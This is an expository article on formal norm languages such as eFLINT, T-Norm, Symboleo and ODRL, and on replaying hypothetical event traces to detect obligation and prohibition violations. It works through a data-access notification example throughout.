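# Machine-readable norms for software agents: checking compliance before runtime with hypothetical event traces

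## What norms, events and traces are, and when compliance can be checked

A norm is a rule about what an agent must do, must not do or may do. The agent can be a person, a company or a program that acts on someone's behalf. If someone writes the norm in a formal language, in which every expression has a defined meaning, a program can check whether a sequence of events complies with the norm. A designer can make up the events before the agent runs, and so learn what would count as a breach while the agent is still easy to change.

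*A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) uses the example of a norm that requires anyone who accesses a dataset to notify its controller, the party in charge of the data, within ten time steps. In the paper's sample case, Amy controls a set of X-rays and a user named Bob opens it at step 9, so he must notify her by step 19. Suppose Bob reads some images, closes the file at step 11 and does nothing more, and step 19 passes without Amy being notified. This is a trace, an ordered sequence of events with the states they lead to, and it breaks the norm. The trace is hypothetical because nobody recorded it from a working system, but its compliance can be checked as definitely as that of a real one.

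This technique has gone furthest into practice on data-exchange platforms, through which organisations give each other access to datasets. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) describes a Dutch platform, released in October 2025, that checks data transactions against a set of norms, which ran to 1,543 lines of code in April 2026. The norms are written in eFLINT, a programming language for laws, contracts and policies, and are partly meant to ensure that the parties to a transaction agree on a lawful purpose, as the GDPR, the European privacy regulation, requires. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) applies eFLINT to access and use of personal data across distributed systems. Care robots and other machines that assist people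 raise similar questions. *Disobedience in normative multi-agent systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a house robot that must fetch what its owner asks for and a robot guide dog that must follow commands. Agents built on language models can also act as well as talk, because they call software tools. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) expects such agents to control heat, money and safety in people's homes.

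### Obligations, events and states

An obligation is something an agent must do, a prohibition something it must not do, and a permission something it may do. Logicians usually define the last two from the first. If O(a) means "a is obligatory" and ¬a means "not doing a", then a is prohibited when O(¬a) holds and permitted when O(¬a) does not hold. On this definition, any act the norms don't mention is permitted. *Artificial Institutions* (Fornara, Viganò and colleagues, 2008) adopts that default for every institutional action an agent has the authority to perform. In eFLINT, by contrast, performing such an action is a violation unless some rule or statement has made it permissible. The same gap in a contract can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, so readers need to know which default was used to interpret a verdict properly.

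Legal obligations are also owed to someone. eFLINT follows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that one party's duty is always another party's claim. Bob owes Amy the duty to notify, and a program that stores both names can report who is in breach and who is entitled to complain.

An event is anything that happens at one step and can change the state. Some events have a performer, such as Bob opening the file, while others, such as an earthquake or the passage of time, have none. *eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "event" only for those without a performer, but here it covers both. The notification norm needs time events because Bob breaks it by doing nothing. If the passing of step 19 were not an event, the trace would contain no point at which the breach occurs.

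A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Facts about norms belong to it too: once Bob has opened the X-rays, the state contains the fact that he owes Amy a notice by step 19. Each event adds facts to the state or removes them, so that a trace has the form

s₀ –e₁→ s₁ –e₂→ s₂ … –eₙ→ sₙ

where the s are states and the e are events. Violations can turn up in either place. A prohibited action is a fault in one of the arrows, while an unmet obligation is a fault in one of the states. van Binsbergen and colleagues in 2020 accordingly separated action-compliant traces from duty-compliant ones, and showed with a small example that a trace can be the first without being the second. A child, Bob, asks his mother Alice for help with his homework, which he has the power to do and which gives her a duty to help. The homework falls due. Alice then helps, too late. Every action in the sequence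 was permitted and the duty was violated all the same. The X-ray trace is of this type, if Bob had permission to open the file, and a checker that merely compared each action with a list of allowed actions would pass it.

The concepts of obligation and permission come from deontic logic. Ernst Mally published the first formal system in 1926, but it implied that something ought to be the case if and only if it is the case. G. H. von Wright published the first plausible system in 1951. The treatment of events and their effects comes from the event calculus of Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot (1986), a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. *Answer Set Programming for Flexible Payroll Management* (2024) lists legal reasoning among the applications of the event calculus and describes the discrete version, in which events take no time and occur at separate points, much like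 the numbered steps in Bob's case. *Normative Systems* quotes a 1993 proposal by Andrew Jones and Sergot that law, computer systems and many organisations are all examples of interacting agents governed by norms. Electronic institutions, which combine a machine-readable set of roles and norms with software that admits agents and holds them to the rules, followed at the end of the 1990s. Fornara and colleagues trace them to the work of Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra. eFLINT, from 2020, draws on all of this work.

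### Ability, permission and power

What Bob can do, what he may do and what his act brings about in law are distinct but easily confused. If he has the password, he can open the X-rays whether or not anyone has given him permission. Institutional power differs from both ability and permission. It is the capacity to change people's obligations, permissions or other legal relations by performing an act. For example, a buyer who signs a purchase agreement creates a duty to pay.

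Two examples from Fornara and colleagues show the difference between ability, power and permission. The president of a society opens the annual meeting by saying that it is open. An ordinary member is able to say the same sentence, but this does not open the meeting because the member lacks the power to do so. In the other example, the owner of a car sells it after promising their spouse not to. The sale is valid and the buyer owns the car, because the seller had the power to sell it, but the seller did not have permission and has broken a commitment.

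A language that merged power with permission would get the second case wrong, since it would treat the forbidden sale as if it had never taken place. For this reason, eFLINT changed in its third version so that an action always has its effects when an agent performs it, permitted or not, and the lack of permission counts separately as a violation. Under the notification norm, an intruder who opens the X-rays without permission therefore commits a violation and also acquires the duty to notify Amy. If forbidden acts had no effects, the intruder would have no such duty.

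### Why violations need a place in the model

A designer can make some norms impossible to break, which is usually called regimentation. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with first separating it, in this field, from regulation, which leaves agents able to disobey. In their banking example, a bank's software can refuse every withdrawal that would overdraw an account, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because the cheque book is outside the software. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, describe electronic institutions in which programs called governors stand between each agent and the institution and let through only the actions that the rules permit.

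Governors work on prohibitions because a forbidden action has to pass through some point in the system before it takes effect, and the governor can block it there. An omission gives the governor nothing to intercept, so to regiment an obligation, the system would have to perform the required act itself. Sometimes it can. For example, a platform could automatically message Amy to say that Bob had opened her X-rays. But as Esterhuyse and colleagues explain the norm, it is also meant to ensure that she learns the purpose of the access, which only Bob may know. The difficulty is clearer in commerce, where a marketplace cannot make a seller ship goods.

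Criado and colleagues encountered the problem in mWater, a simulated market for water rights based on Spanish law. One norm required the parties to register any transfer within fifteen days of signing it, but a local rule left them responsible for starting the registration. If they signed and did not register, the seller could keep using the right, and the institution could not observe the breach until a dispute arose. Their remedy was a grievance procedure, which deals with violations after they happen.

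Physical quantities are also hard to regiment. Ghoroghi points out that a verifier placed between an agent and a heating system can refuse a bad command but cannot guarantee that the room stays within its temperature limits, because weather or a faulty model may still push the temperature outside them.

A separate argument is that regimentation is often undesirable even where it is feasible. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency, and Slavkovik and colleagues give a similar one of a driverless taxi whose passenger needs a doctor. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a rule can list all such exceptions only in small, controlled environments, which seems right for roads but less obviously right for a database with five operations. The argument from omissions is stronger because it holds however well the drafters have foreseen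 the exceptions.

Either way, a formal model has to contain the violations. In the terms of *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), regimentation makes some of a system's paths inaccessible, whereas a sanction leaves them open and discourages agents from taking them. If a modeller left out every path on which Bob fails to notify, a search for violations would find none, however the agent was designed, and the result would be worthless. Norms that apply only after a violation would never take effect either. Fornara and Colombetti, in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, attach to each norm the sanctions for breaking it. *Governing Governance* describes a chain of norms on a railway, in which each later norm applies only when someone has broken the one before: a passenger must buy a ticket, a passenger without one must pay a fine, and the guard should put off the train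 anyone who refuses to pay.

### Interpretation, qualification and assessment

Getting from a legal text to a verdict takes three steps, which the eFLINT papers draw from legal practice and John Searle's philosophy of institutions. Interpretation turns the text into a definite rule. Qualification gives legal meaning to what happened. Assessment applies the rule to the qualified facts.

The first two call for judgment. The GDPR contains deliberately vague phrases such as "undue delay", and a drafter who encodes that phrase as ten time steps makes a choice that a court might reject. To illustrate qualification, van Binsbergen and colleagues in 2020 gave the example of a raised arm, which is a request to speak in a classroom and a bid at an auction. The X-ray example raises similar questions. Does a nightly backup that copies the files count as access, and if so, by whom? Has Bob notified Amy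 if his message went into her spam folder?

Only assessment is fully automatic, though software helps with the rest. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe an editor in which language-processing software proposes a first formal version of a legal text, a legal expert completes and verifies it, and a software expert refines the resulting code. They also show how to write a qualification as a rule, so that a bidder's raised hand automatically counts as a bid at the next price while an object is on display. But a person has decided that the rule is right, and someone else may dispute it.

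Whoever writes a hypothetical trace settles the second step by stipulation. If the trace contains "Bob accesses the X-rays", the program treats the act as an access without further checking. This simplifies the check but postpones disputes about backups and spam folders until there are real events to classify.

### Before, during and after operation

van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish three occasions for checking compliance. Before a system runs, a checker can compare a model of its design with the norms. While it runs, a monitor can test events as they occur. Afterwards an auditor can go through the complete logs of some period. The middle occasion covers two rather different activities, which van Binsbergen (2021), in *Domain-Specific Languages and Normative Reasoning*, keeps apart: software may consult the norms before it lets an action through, or it may let the action happen and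 then respond to the violation in some way laid down in advance.

The three checks give different information about the notification norm. A check on the design might show that Bob's software agent has no step that sends a notice, so every access it makes will end in a violation unless a person intervenes. A monitor at step 15 can detect that a particular duty is still open with four steps left, in time for a reminder. The audit finds an access at step 9 and no notice to Amy by step 19, too late to prevent the violation. Only the design check comes early enough to avoid both a violation and a reminder, but it must be done without knowing what users will do or fail to do. Van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that the later checks remain necessary in practice. They add that the rules may change while a system is running.

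The same formal norm and the same notion of a trace can be used whenever compliance is checked, but the source of the events varies. The first version of eFLINT already accepted historical and hypothetical cases in one format, so it assessed traces copied from a log in the same way as invented ones.

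## How a norm is written so that a program can evaluate it

To check a trace, a program needs a norm that specifies when it takes effect, what it then requires or forbids, and by when. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact, commonly write a norm as a triple (C, Z, D), where C is the activation condition, Z is what the agent must bring about or avoid, and D is the deadline. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) marks Z with an O for an obligation or a P for a prohibition. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) adds a fourth element, a sanction, which takes effect in the state where the agent breaks the norm.

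In this form the notification norm is an obligation with the following parts:

- C: x has just accessed a dataset that y controls.
- Z: x notifies y of the access.
- D: ten time steps have passed since the access.

For Bob and Amy, C is true at step 9 and D at step 19. Each part of the triple has to be true or false in a single state, and "ten time steps have passed" can only be true of a state that contains a clock. The triple cannot count steps. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that no triple can distinguish the trace s₁, s₂, s₃ from the trace s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃, which stays in its first state one step longer. A model of the notification norm must therefore store the time of the access in the state and advance a counter at each time event.

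### Violation as a formula

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds to ordinary logic some operators for what is true later in a run. With φ and ψ standing for any statements, they are:

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"): ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now until just before it.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.

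Bob breaks the notification norm if he accesses the data and then sends no notice up to and including the deadline. A first attempt at the second half would be ¬Z U D, "no notice until the deadline". But this only requires ¬Z at the steps before D. If Bob sent his notice at step 19 exactly, ¬Z U D would still be true and a checker would report a violation. Repeating ¬Z on the right-hand side corrects the error. Since the access can come anywhere in the trace, the whole condition goes inside an F, with ∧ for "and":

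F(C ∧ (¬Z U (D ∧ ¬Z)))

In the original trace, C is true at step 9, there is no notice from step 9 to step 18, and the deadline arrives at step 19, still without a notice. The formula is true, so the trace contains a violation. If Bob writes to Amy at step 15, the run of steps without a notice ends before the deadline and the formula is false.

With a prohibition, Z is the breach itself. Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, use an Italian rule that libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its distribution. C is the release of the DVD, Z is a loan and D is the end of the two years. A library breaks the rule by lending while D has not yet come true:

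F(C ∧ (¬D U (Z ∧ ¬D)))

The two formulas treat an obligatory act on the deadline step as on time and a forbidden act on that step as no longer a violation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan use the same convention, but write the conditions with operators that refer back from the state in which the breach occurs. Their conditions identify that state, while the formulas above only determine whether the trace contains such a state.

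Dell'Anna and colleagues treat obligations the same way but prohibitions differently. For them, a deadline ends the prohibition only if it falls strictly between the activation and the forbidden act, so a library that lends the DVD at the step when the two years end has broken the rule. With ∨ for "or", the condition for a violation is F(C ∧ (Z ∨ X(¬D U Z))). Alechina, Dastani and Logan co-wrote both papers, so even closely related work can differ on this point. The safest way to find out what a tool does is to give it a trace with the forbidden act on the deadline step.

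Once a norm is in this form, a program can check a finite trace in time proportional to the trace's length. It is much harder to find a triple that separates a given set of good traces from a set of bad ones. Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

### Instances and their life cycle

The formulas give wrong results when the same norm applies twice. Suppose Bob opens the X-rays at step 9 and notifies Amy at step 10, then opens them again at step 12 and sends a second notice at step 20. He has complied both times, since his second deadline was step 22. But C is true at step 12, D is true at step 19 because of the first access, and Bob sends no notice between those steps, so the obligation formula indicates a violation. To avoid these false alarms, a program can create a separate instance of the norm at each activation,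 with its own debtor (the party who owes the duty) and its own deadline.

T-Norm, the rule language that Fornara and colleagues developed, has instances built in. They call them deontic relations. In simplified notation, the notification norm would look like this:

```
ON access e1 by x to data of y, at time t
THEN
  COMPUTE limit = t + 11
  CREATE relation r with debtor x
  ON notice e2 from x to y about e1, BEFORE limit
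  THEN r is fulfilled
  ELSE r is violated
```

The phrase "about e1" ties each notice to one access, which removes the false alarm. The limit is eleven steps after the access because BEFORE, taken literally, excludes the limit itself. The notation has no keyword for obligation. If the drafter swaps "fulfilled" and "violated", the rule prohibits notifying Amy within ten steps of the access.

A norm is inactive for an agent until condition C comes true. That instance of the norm is then active, and in the scheme of Alechina, Dastani and Logan it stays active even if C stops being true. An obligation is fulfilled if the agent does what it requires in time, and violated if the deadline arrives first. It expires if something else ends it, such as when Amy tells Bob at step 14 that he need not write.

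Some languages end a norm instance when its condition stops holding. *How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems* (Roshankish and Fornara, 2024) distinguishes norms that an event activates from norms that hold only during some state of affairs. One example is a ban on dropping litter in a park while a bin is nearby, which stops applying to a visitor who walks away from the bin. In the notification norm, if the drafter made "x has the file open" the condition, and the instance lasted only as long as the condition held, Bob's duty would end without a violation when he closed the file at step 11.

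Languages also differ over what to call a prohibition that nobody has broken by the time it ends. In T-Norm, it is "fulfilled". In a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) draft on the semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a widely used notation for licences and data policies, its state is "not-set". For Dell'Anna and colleagues, a trace obeys a norm unless it violates the norm, even if the norm never became active. Counts of "fulfilled" norms from different tools therefore can't safely be compared.

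### Traces that end before the deadline

Suppose a trace stops at step 15 and Bob has not yet notified Amy. He has not complied, but he has four steps left, so he has not violated the norm either. Alechina, Dastani and Logan adopt a definition from runtime verification research with a third verdict for such cases. A finite trace satisfies a norm if every possible continuation complies with it, violates the norm if no continuation does, and is inconclusive otherwise. Bob's trace is inconclusive because he might notify Amy at step 16 or might never notify her.

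A checker with only two verdicts will pass this trace, as does the definition of obeying in Dell'Anna and colleagues. This mistake is easy to make with hypothetical traces because the person who writes the trace also decides where it stops. A trace meant to test the notification norm should run at least ten steps past the last access.

The verdict on an instance can also differ from the verdict on the norm as a whole. If Bob notifies Amy at step 15, that instance is permanently fulfilled. The general rule that everyone must always notify remains inconclusive, since someone may later open another dataset without notifying anyone. A violation is final for both the instance and the norm, because it depends only on what has already happened. No finite trace can violate an obligation without a deadline, and Fornara and colleagues remark that such an obligation gives the agent no incentive to act.

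### Obligations that do not fit the basic pattern

The obligation formula is for things that an agent must achieve once. A duty to maintain something needs another pattern. Suppose Bob must keep the X-rays encrypted for as long as he has them open. Under the obligation formula, a single encrypted moment would be enough. What should count as a violation is any unencrypted moment before he closes the file, which is the prohibition formula with ¬Z in place of Z:

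F(C ∧ (¬D U (¬Z ∧ ¬D)))

*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) treats these maintenance obligations as a type of their own.

A prohibition is usually defined as an obligation not to act. This definition works if the obligation is to maintain something, in this case to keep refraining from lending the DVD until the two years are over. Fornara and colleagues object that lending the DVD once would fulfil an obligation to lend it, whereas refraining once does not fulfil a prohibition on lending it. Their objection holds only if the obligation is to achieve something.

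Drafters sometimes turn an obligation into a prohibition to save work. Roshankish and Fornara suggest replacing a rule that students must return to their classrooms within five minutes of the bell with a rule that nobody may remain in the courtyard after those five minutes. A monitor then has to record only the violations, not a fulfilment for every punctual student. The two rules are not quite equivalent, since a student who has gone into the street instead of returning to class breaks the original rule but not the replacement.

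Some deadlines depend on when the norm is activated. For example, drivers who enter Milan's restricted traffic zone between 7:30 and 19:30 must pay five euros by midnight of the same day, so a program has to calculate a new deadline for each day's entries. T-Norm specifies this calculation in its COMPUTE line. According to Roshankish and Fornara, ODRL 2.2 cannot specify such a calculation.

The Milan rule also shows how a small choice in the code can determine whether someone has complied. The 2021 version by Fornara and colleagues uses separate variables for the payer and the car's owner, so anyone's payment counts. *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, by Roshankish and Fornara, uses a single variable for both. If a friend pays the toll, the owner has complied under the first version but is in violation under the second.

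Recurring obligations are hard to define, even in a logic made for the purpose. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), an agent has an obligation only if no new violation of the same norm occurs before the obligation's deadline. With monthly rent, this has the strange result that the duty to pay for June appears only after the lease has started. Creating one instance of the obligation per month, each with its own deadline, avoids this problem.

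### Exceptions and repair duties

An exception can enter a norm in several places. Firefighters, in an example from Roshankish and Fornara, do not have to pay for train tickets. For them the norm never becomes active, so the exception belongs in C. In another example, a library forbids everyone except teachers to borrow a certain book. The prohibition is in force, but a loan to a teacher does not count as a breach of it, so the exception belongs in Z. A later event can also cancel an active instance, as when Amy releases Bob from his duty. If E stands for her message, a violation now requires that neither the notice nor the release has come by the deadline:

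F(C ∧ ((¬Z ∧ ¬E) U (D ∧ ¬Z ∧ ¬E)))

A drafter who has to rewrite the formula for every exception will eventually make a mistake, so T-Norm keeps exceptions as separate rules that take priority over the norms. It treats a permission as an exception to a prohibition, not as a separate concept, and an exemption as an exception to an obligation. In T-Norm, an unrelated event can cancel a norm only if the norm binds a specific person, as the Milan toll does, and not a whole group, as the ban on lending DVDs does.

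The railway passenger's fine is what logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises from a violation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days. If the customer fails to do so, they must pay it with 5 percent interest within 15 days, and if they fail again, with 10 percent interest within a month. This rule is written as three triples. The activation condition of the second and third norms is the violation of the norm before, so the state must record each violation.

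The violation formula does not determine whether Bob still owes Amy a notice at step 20. Alechina, Dastani and Logan end an instance in the state after its violation, so under their approach he no longer owes the notice unless another norm requires it. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* describes a scheme in which an instance stays active until the agent has done what it requires, however late. Both patterns exist in real life. Roshankish and Fornara contrast the Milan driver, who after midnight still owes the toll as well as a fine, with the student whose late assignment the teacher will not mark. They call the driver's duty a standing obligation. A standing obligation seems the better reading of the notification norm, since Amy has as much reason to know about the access at step 20 as at step 19, but the drafter has to write it into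 the norm.

Repair duties also came up in a dispute over whether LTL can represent norms. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argued that LTL might be unsuitable, using an example about privacy. Nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorisation, but destroying the data before accessing it makes up for collecting it illegally. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. The paper translated "permitted" as "will eventually happen". It described a run in which someone without authorisation collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal data. This run satisfies all the translated rules, even though the medical data was collected illegally.

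Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation and not in LTL. To say that something is permitted is not to predict that it will happen. They classified the runs directly instead, and in their later survey with Logan the violating runs are those that satisfy

F(¬authorised ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))

The run from the 2014 paper satisfies this formula and so counts as a violation, as it should. The reply succeeds at sorting traces, which is what a compliance checker does. Someone must still decide beforehand which runs are violations, and nothing in the finished formula is labelled as a permission or an obligation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan add that in real life the data would have to be destroyed within a time limit. A checker of finite traces needs that limit, because no finite trace can show that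 someone will never destroy the data.

### What the main languages can express

Some languages, including eFLINT and InstAL (a language for describing institutions), attach norms to actions rather than states of affairs. The notation in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) does the same. Each norm consists of an operator, an activating action, a target action, a deadline and a penalty. The notification norm becomes (obligation, access, notify, 10, penalty), with the ten steps counted from the end of the access. A planning program can use the penalty to weigh a violation against the goals that the violation would serve.

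Because actions take time in this model, the drafter must also say whether a norm concerns starting the action or completing it. In an earthquake scenario from the same paper, one norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, but building one takes four units. If the norm prohibited only building that starts and ends within the three units, nobody could violate it.

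Symboleo is a specification language for legal contracts from the University of Ottawa. As in eFLINT, each obligation has a debtor and a creditor, here Bob and Amy. Violating one obligation can trigger another. Symboleo also represents powers, such as a seller's power to suspend delivery when the buyer has not paid. An obligation can therefore be suspended and later resumed, whereas the triple has no suspended state.

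ODRL began around 2000 as a language for digital rights, and version 2.2 has been a W3C recommendation since 2018. It has permissions, prohibitions and duties, and a vocabulary of common actions such as playing, printing or distributing a file, but it cannot straightforwardly express the notification norm. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, in *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, point out that the user must fulfil a duty attached to a permission before performing the permitted act. On this reading, ODRL cannot model their example of a norm that allows the collection of personal data but requires its deletion within one month. Bob would likewise have to notify Amy of the access before making it. The drafter could try a standalone obligation instead, but ODRL cannot calculate a deadline ten steps after each access.

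| Language | What activates a norm | Deadlines | Exceptions and repair | Notification norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple with LTL | A fact about the state | A fact about the state, so the model needs a clock | Written into the formulas by hand | Yes, with one instance per access |
| T-Norm | An event | Calculated at activation | Exceptions are separate rules with priority | Yes |
| Action tuples (Shams and colleagues) | The end of an action | A number of time units after that action | A penalty for each violation | Yes, but with no creditor |
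| Symboleo | An event or situation | Can be relative to an event | A violation can trigger duties and powers | Yes |
| ODRL 2.2 | Constraints that hold | Fixed dates, not calculated ones | Remedies for breaking a prohibition | Not directly |

T-Norm also differs from the triple in how it treats groups. When a DVD comes out in Italy, T-Norm creates one relation that binds every library, and each library that lends the disc too early adds a violation to that relation. Under Alechina, Dastani and Logan's definition, the first forbidden loan ends the instance, and a second loan goes unreported unless the norm has become active again. This difference doesn't affect a yes-or-no verdict on a trace, but it matters if someone wants to know who broke the rule.

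### The state of ODRL's semantics in 2026

ODRL's official documents define its terms in ordinary prose, so two programs can interpret the same policy in different but defensible ways. Bonatti and colleagues presented seven open issues at a W3C workshop in London in July 2026. One is whether fulfilling a duty once covers all later acts, as when a user registers with a website, or only one act, as with pay-per-view. Another is whether a duty that names several people binds them jointly, binds each of them, or is satisfied when any one of them acts. The documents also do not specify whether an act that no rule mentions is allowed.

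A group of volunteers at the W3C has been drafting a formal semantics, which the minutes of a January 2026 meeting list as "In Progress" (W3C, 2026). The draft specifies an evaluator, a program that takes a policy, a description of the world and a requested action, and determines whether the action is permitted. The draft works through examples of permissions and prohibitions in detail, but in April 2026 its section on the evaluator's output, the evaluation report, still read "Pending to be written".

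One of the draft's examples shows how the missing definitions can change the result. Billie may play a song on condition of paying five euros, and the condition has the constraint "Sunday". In the draft, the condition is inactive on other days, so Billie can play the song on a Tuesday without paying. Bonatti and colleagues instead formalise the wording of the 2018 standard, by which a duty is fulfilled only if its constraints are satisfied. The constraint is not satisfied on a Tuesday, so the duty remains unfulfilled and Billie may not play the song, even after paying. They note that some of the standard's examples seem to follow the more lenient reading. Fornara worked on both documents, so the conflict comes from the standard rather than from rival groups of researchers.

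The workshop was meant to lead to a proposal for an official working group, whose charter the W3C community planned to present at the consortium's meeting in Dublin in October 2026. *A Future Path for ODRL* (Iannella, 2026) proposed that the group run from January 2027 to December 2028 and produce a third version of the language, with a semantic model and rules for evaluating policies. Until then, anyone who checks traces against an ODRL policy has to choose a semantics and state which one. One option is to translate the policy into a language that already has a formal semantics. Roshankish and Fornara describe an extended form of ODRL that a program translates into InstAL. A solver can then check compliance and identify which part of the policy an agent has broken.

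## Replaying one hypothetical trace against the norms

A program replays a trace by taking its events one at a time and working out which facts hold after each one. The trace's writer supplies only the starting facts and the events. The program determines what each agent may do at every point, which duties are in force and whether anyone has violated them. According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, eFLINT's original purpose was to assess individual cases this way. They call a case's list of events a scenario.

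### The algorithm

In outline, the program does the following:

```
record = the starting facts
state  = record + every fact the rules derive from it
for each event in the trace:
    if the event is an action that state does not permit:
        report an action violation
    find the event's effects, using state
    mark the facts it ends as false in record
    mark the facts it creates as true in record
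    state = record + every fact the rules derive from it
    for each duty in state:
        if one of the duty's violation conditions is true:
            report a duty violation
```

The record contains the facts that events have created. Each fact persists from one state to the next until another event ends it, which logicians call inertia. The program recalculates derived facts in every state from rules such as "the administrator controls any dataset that has no other controller", so a derived fact disappears when its conditions stop holding. If an event has explicitly ended a fact, no rule can derive it again until another event creates it.

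The program must check whether an action is permitted before applying its effects, because an action can remove its own permission. In Esterhuyse and colleagues' version of the notification norm, Bob may send Amy a notice only while he has a duty to notify her, and the notice ends the duty. If the program applied the effects first, it would report every timely notice as a violation.

The program must also work out all of an event's effects from the state before the event. In an auction example by van Binsbergen and colleagues, closing the bidding takes the object off display and deletes all bids on the displayed object. If the program took the object off display first, it would find nothing on display and delete no bids. If an event both ends and creates the same fact, the fact holds afterwards, so the pseudocode marks created facts last.

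One event can trigger others in the same step, as when a raised hand counts as a bid. If the rules prohibit that bid, the program reports a violation, even though no rule prohibits raising a hand.

A replay finishes only if the rules derive a finite number of facts in each state. For example, a rule that every instant has a next instant would keep the program running forever. Esterhuyse and colleagues accept that eFLINT never finishes evaluating some specifications, and note that this problem has no straightforward general solution.

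### The notification norm in eFLINT

The duty at the centre of the notification norm looks like this in eFLINT:

```
Duty must_notify
  Holder user
  Claimant controller
  Related to access, deadline
  Violated when Holds(elapsed(deadline))
```

Here the holder is Bob and the claimant is Amy. The "access" field stores the access that created the duty, including its time. If Bob opens the X-rays again later, he therefore acquires a second duty with its own deadline and, unlike in the plain LTL formula, the two cannot be confused.

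Opening a dataset creates one such duty towards each of its controllers. Sending a notice ends the corresponding duty. Any user listed in the state may open any dataset that has a controller.

The scenario in the paper ends just after Bob opens the X-rays at instant 9. The table below continues it in two ways. In branch A, Bob notifies Amy in time, and in branch B he does not. The numbers in the first column count events, not instants.

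| Event | What happens | Relevant facts afterwards | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The X-rays become a dataset | The administrator controls them by default | None |
| 2 | Amy becomes their controller | Amy controls them and the default no longer applies | None |
| 3 | Instant 9 becomes available | Amy may open the X-rays at instant 9 | None |
| 4 | Bob becomes a user | Bob may open them too | None |
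| 5 | Bob opens the X-rays at instant 9 | Bob must notify Amy by instant 19, and may do so | None |
| 6A | Bob notifies Amy | Bob has no duty to Amy | None |
| 7A | Instant 19 elapses | Bob has no duty to Amy | None |
| 6B | Instant 19 elapses | Bob still has the duty | Duty to Amy |
| 7B | Bob notifies Amy | Bob has no duty to Amy | None in this state |

The passing of instant 19 causes a violation in branch B but not in branch A. In branch B, the duty then counts as violated in every state until Bob sends the notice. If twenty other events came between 6B and 7B, the program would find this one violation in twenty-one states, so the number of states with a violation is not the number of breaches.

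Bob's late notice at 7B is permitted because his duty continued after the violation. The duty is a standing obligation by default, so a drafter who wanted it to lapse at the deadline would have to write that in.

The replay also shows that Bob no longer has permission to notify Amy after 6A, because the rules derive that permission from the duty. If he sent her a second notice as a courtesy, the program would report a prohibited action, which the drafters probably did not intend.

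A designer can explore both branches without entering the first five events twice. The first eFLINT interpreter had a command for returning to an earlier state. In a sample session from 2020, van Binsbergen and colleagues have Chloe help David with his homework, then return to the state before she helped and let the homework fall due without her help. The program immediately reports that Chloe has violated her duty.

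### Missing events and missing facts

Branch B contains a violation only because its author included the passing of instant 19, since no other event moves the clock. Esterhuyse and colleagues had the same problem when they used a solver to look for violations of the norm. The solver found none until they added a rule that made time advance with each state.

The violation condition is true only if instant 19 itself has elapsed, so a trace that jumps from instant 18 to instant 20 never makes it true. The drafter could prevent this error by testing whether any instant from the deadline onwards has elapsed. The time written into an action also need not be consistent with the clock. A trace can make instant 19 elapse and only then have Bob open the X-rays "at instant 9", which makes his duty overdue as soon as it arises.

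A notice at instant 19 is in time if it comes before the passing of instant 19 in the trace, and late if it comes after. Whoever writes the trace may choose the order without realising it.

In a running system, timers can supply the missing events. Van Binsbergen and colleagues described in 2020 how the party owed a duty can start a timer when the duty arises and tell the interpreter when the time is up. A hypothetical trace has no timer, so its author has to add the message that the time is up.

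Ordinary facts can be missing too. If event 4 were left out, the state would not list Bob as a user, and the program would report his access as a prohibited action. By default, eFLINT treats a fact as false if the state neither contains nor implies it. The drafter can declare a type of fact "open" if it can only come from outside the program, such as who has registered for an auction. A missing fact of that type is then unknown instead of false, and when the original interpreter needs it, it stops and prompts for a value.

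A tester can change a verdict by listing the possible users in advance. If the specification contains a complete list of users, a rule about "every user" covers everyone on the list. Otherwise it covers only the users in the current state. For example, if a tester declares that the only possible users are Amy, Bob and Chloe, the rules would permit Chloe to open the X-rays, although no event has made her a user. Van Binsbergen and colleagues warn that such errors are hard to diagnose, because a later addition to the specification can introduce the list.

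### Conditions about absent facts

The administrator controls the dataset by default only if nobody else does. The original interpreter handled such negative conditions incorrectly. When Esterhuyse and colleagues ran the X-ray scenario on it, Bob acquired two duties, one to Amy and one to the administrator, although Amy controlled the dataset. In branch A, this would cause a false alarm. After Bob notified Amy and instant 19 elapsed, the program would report that he had violated a duty to the administrator, which he should never have had.

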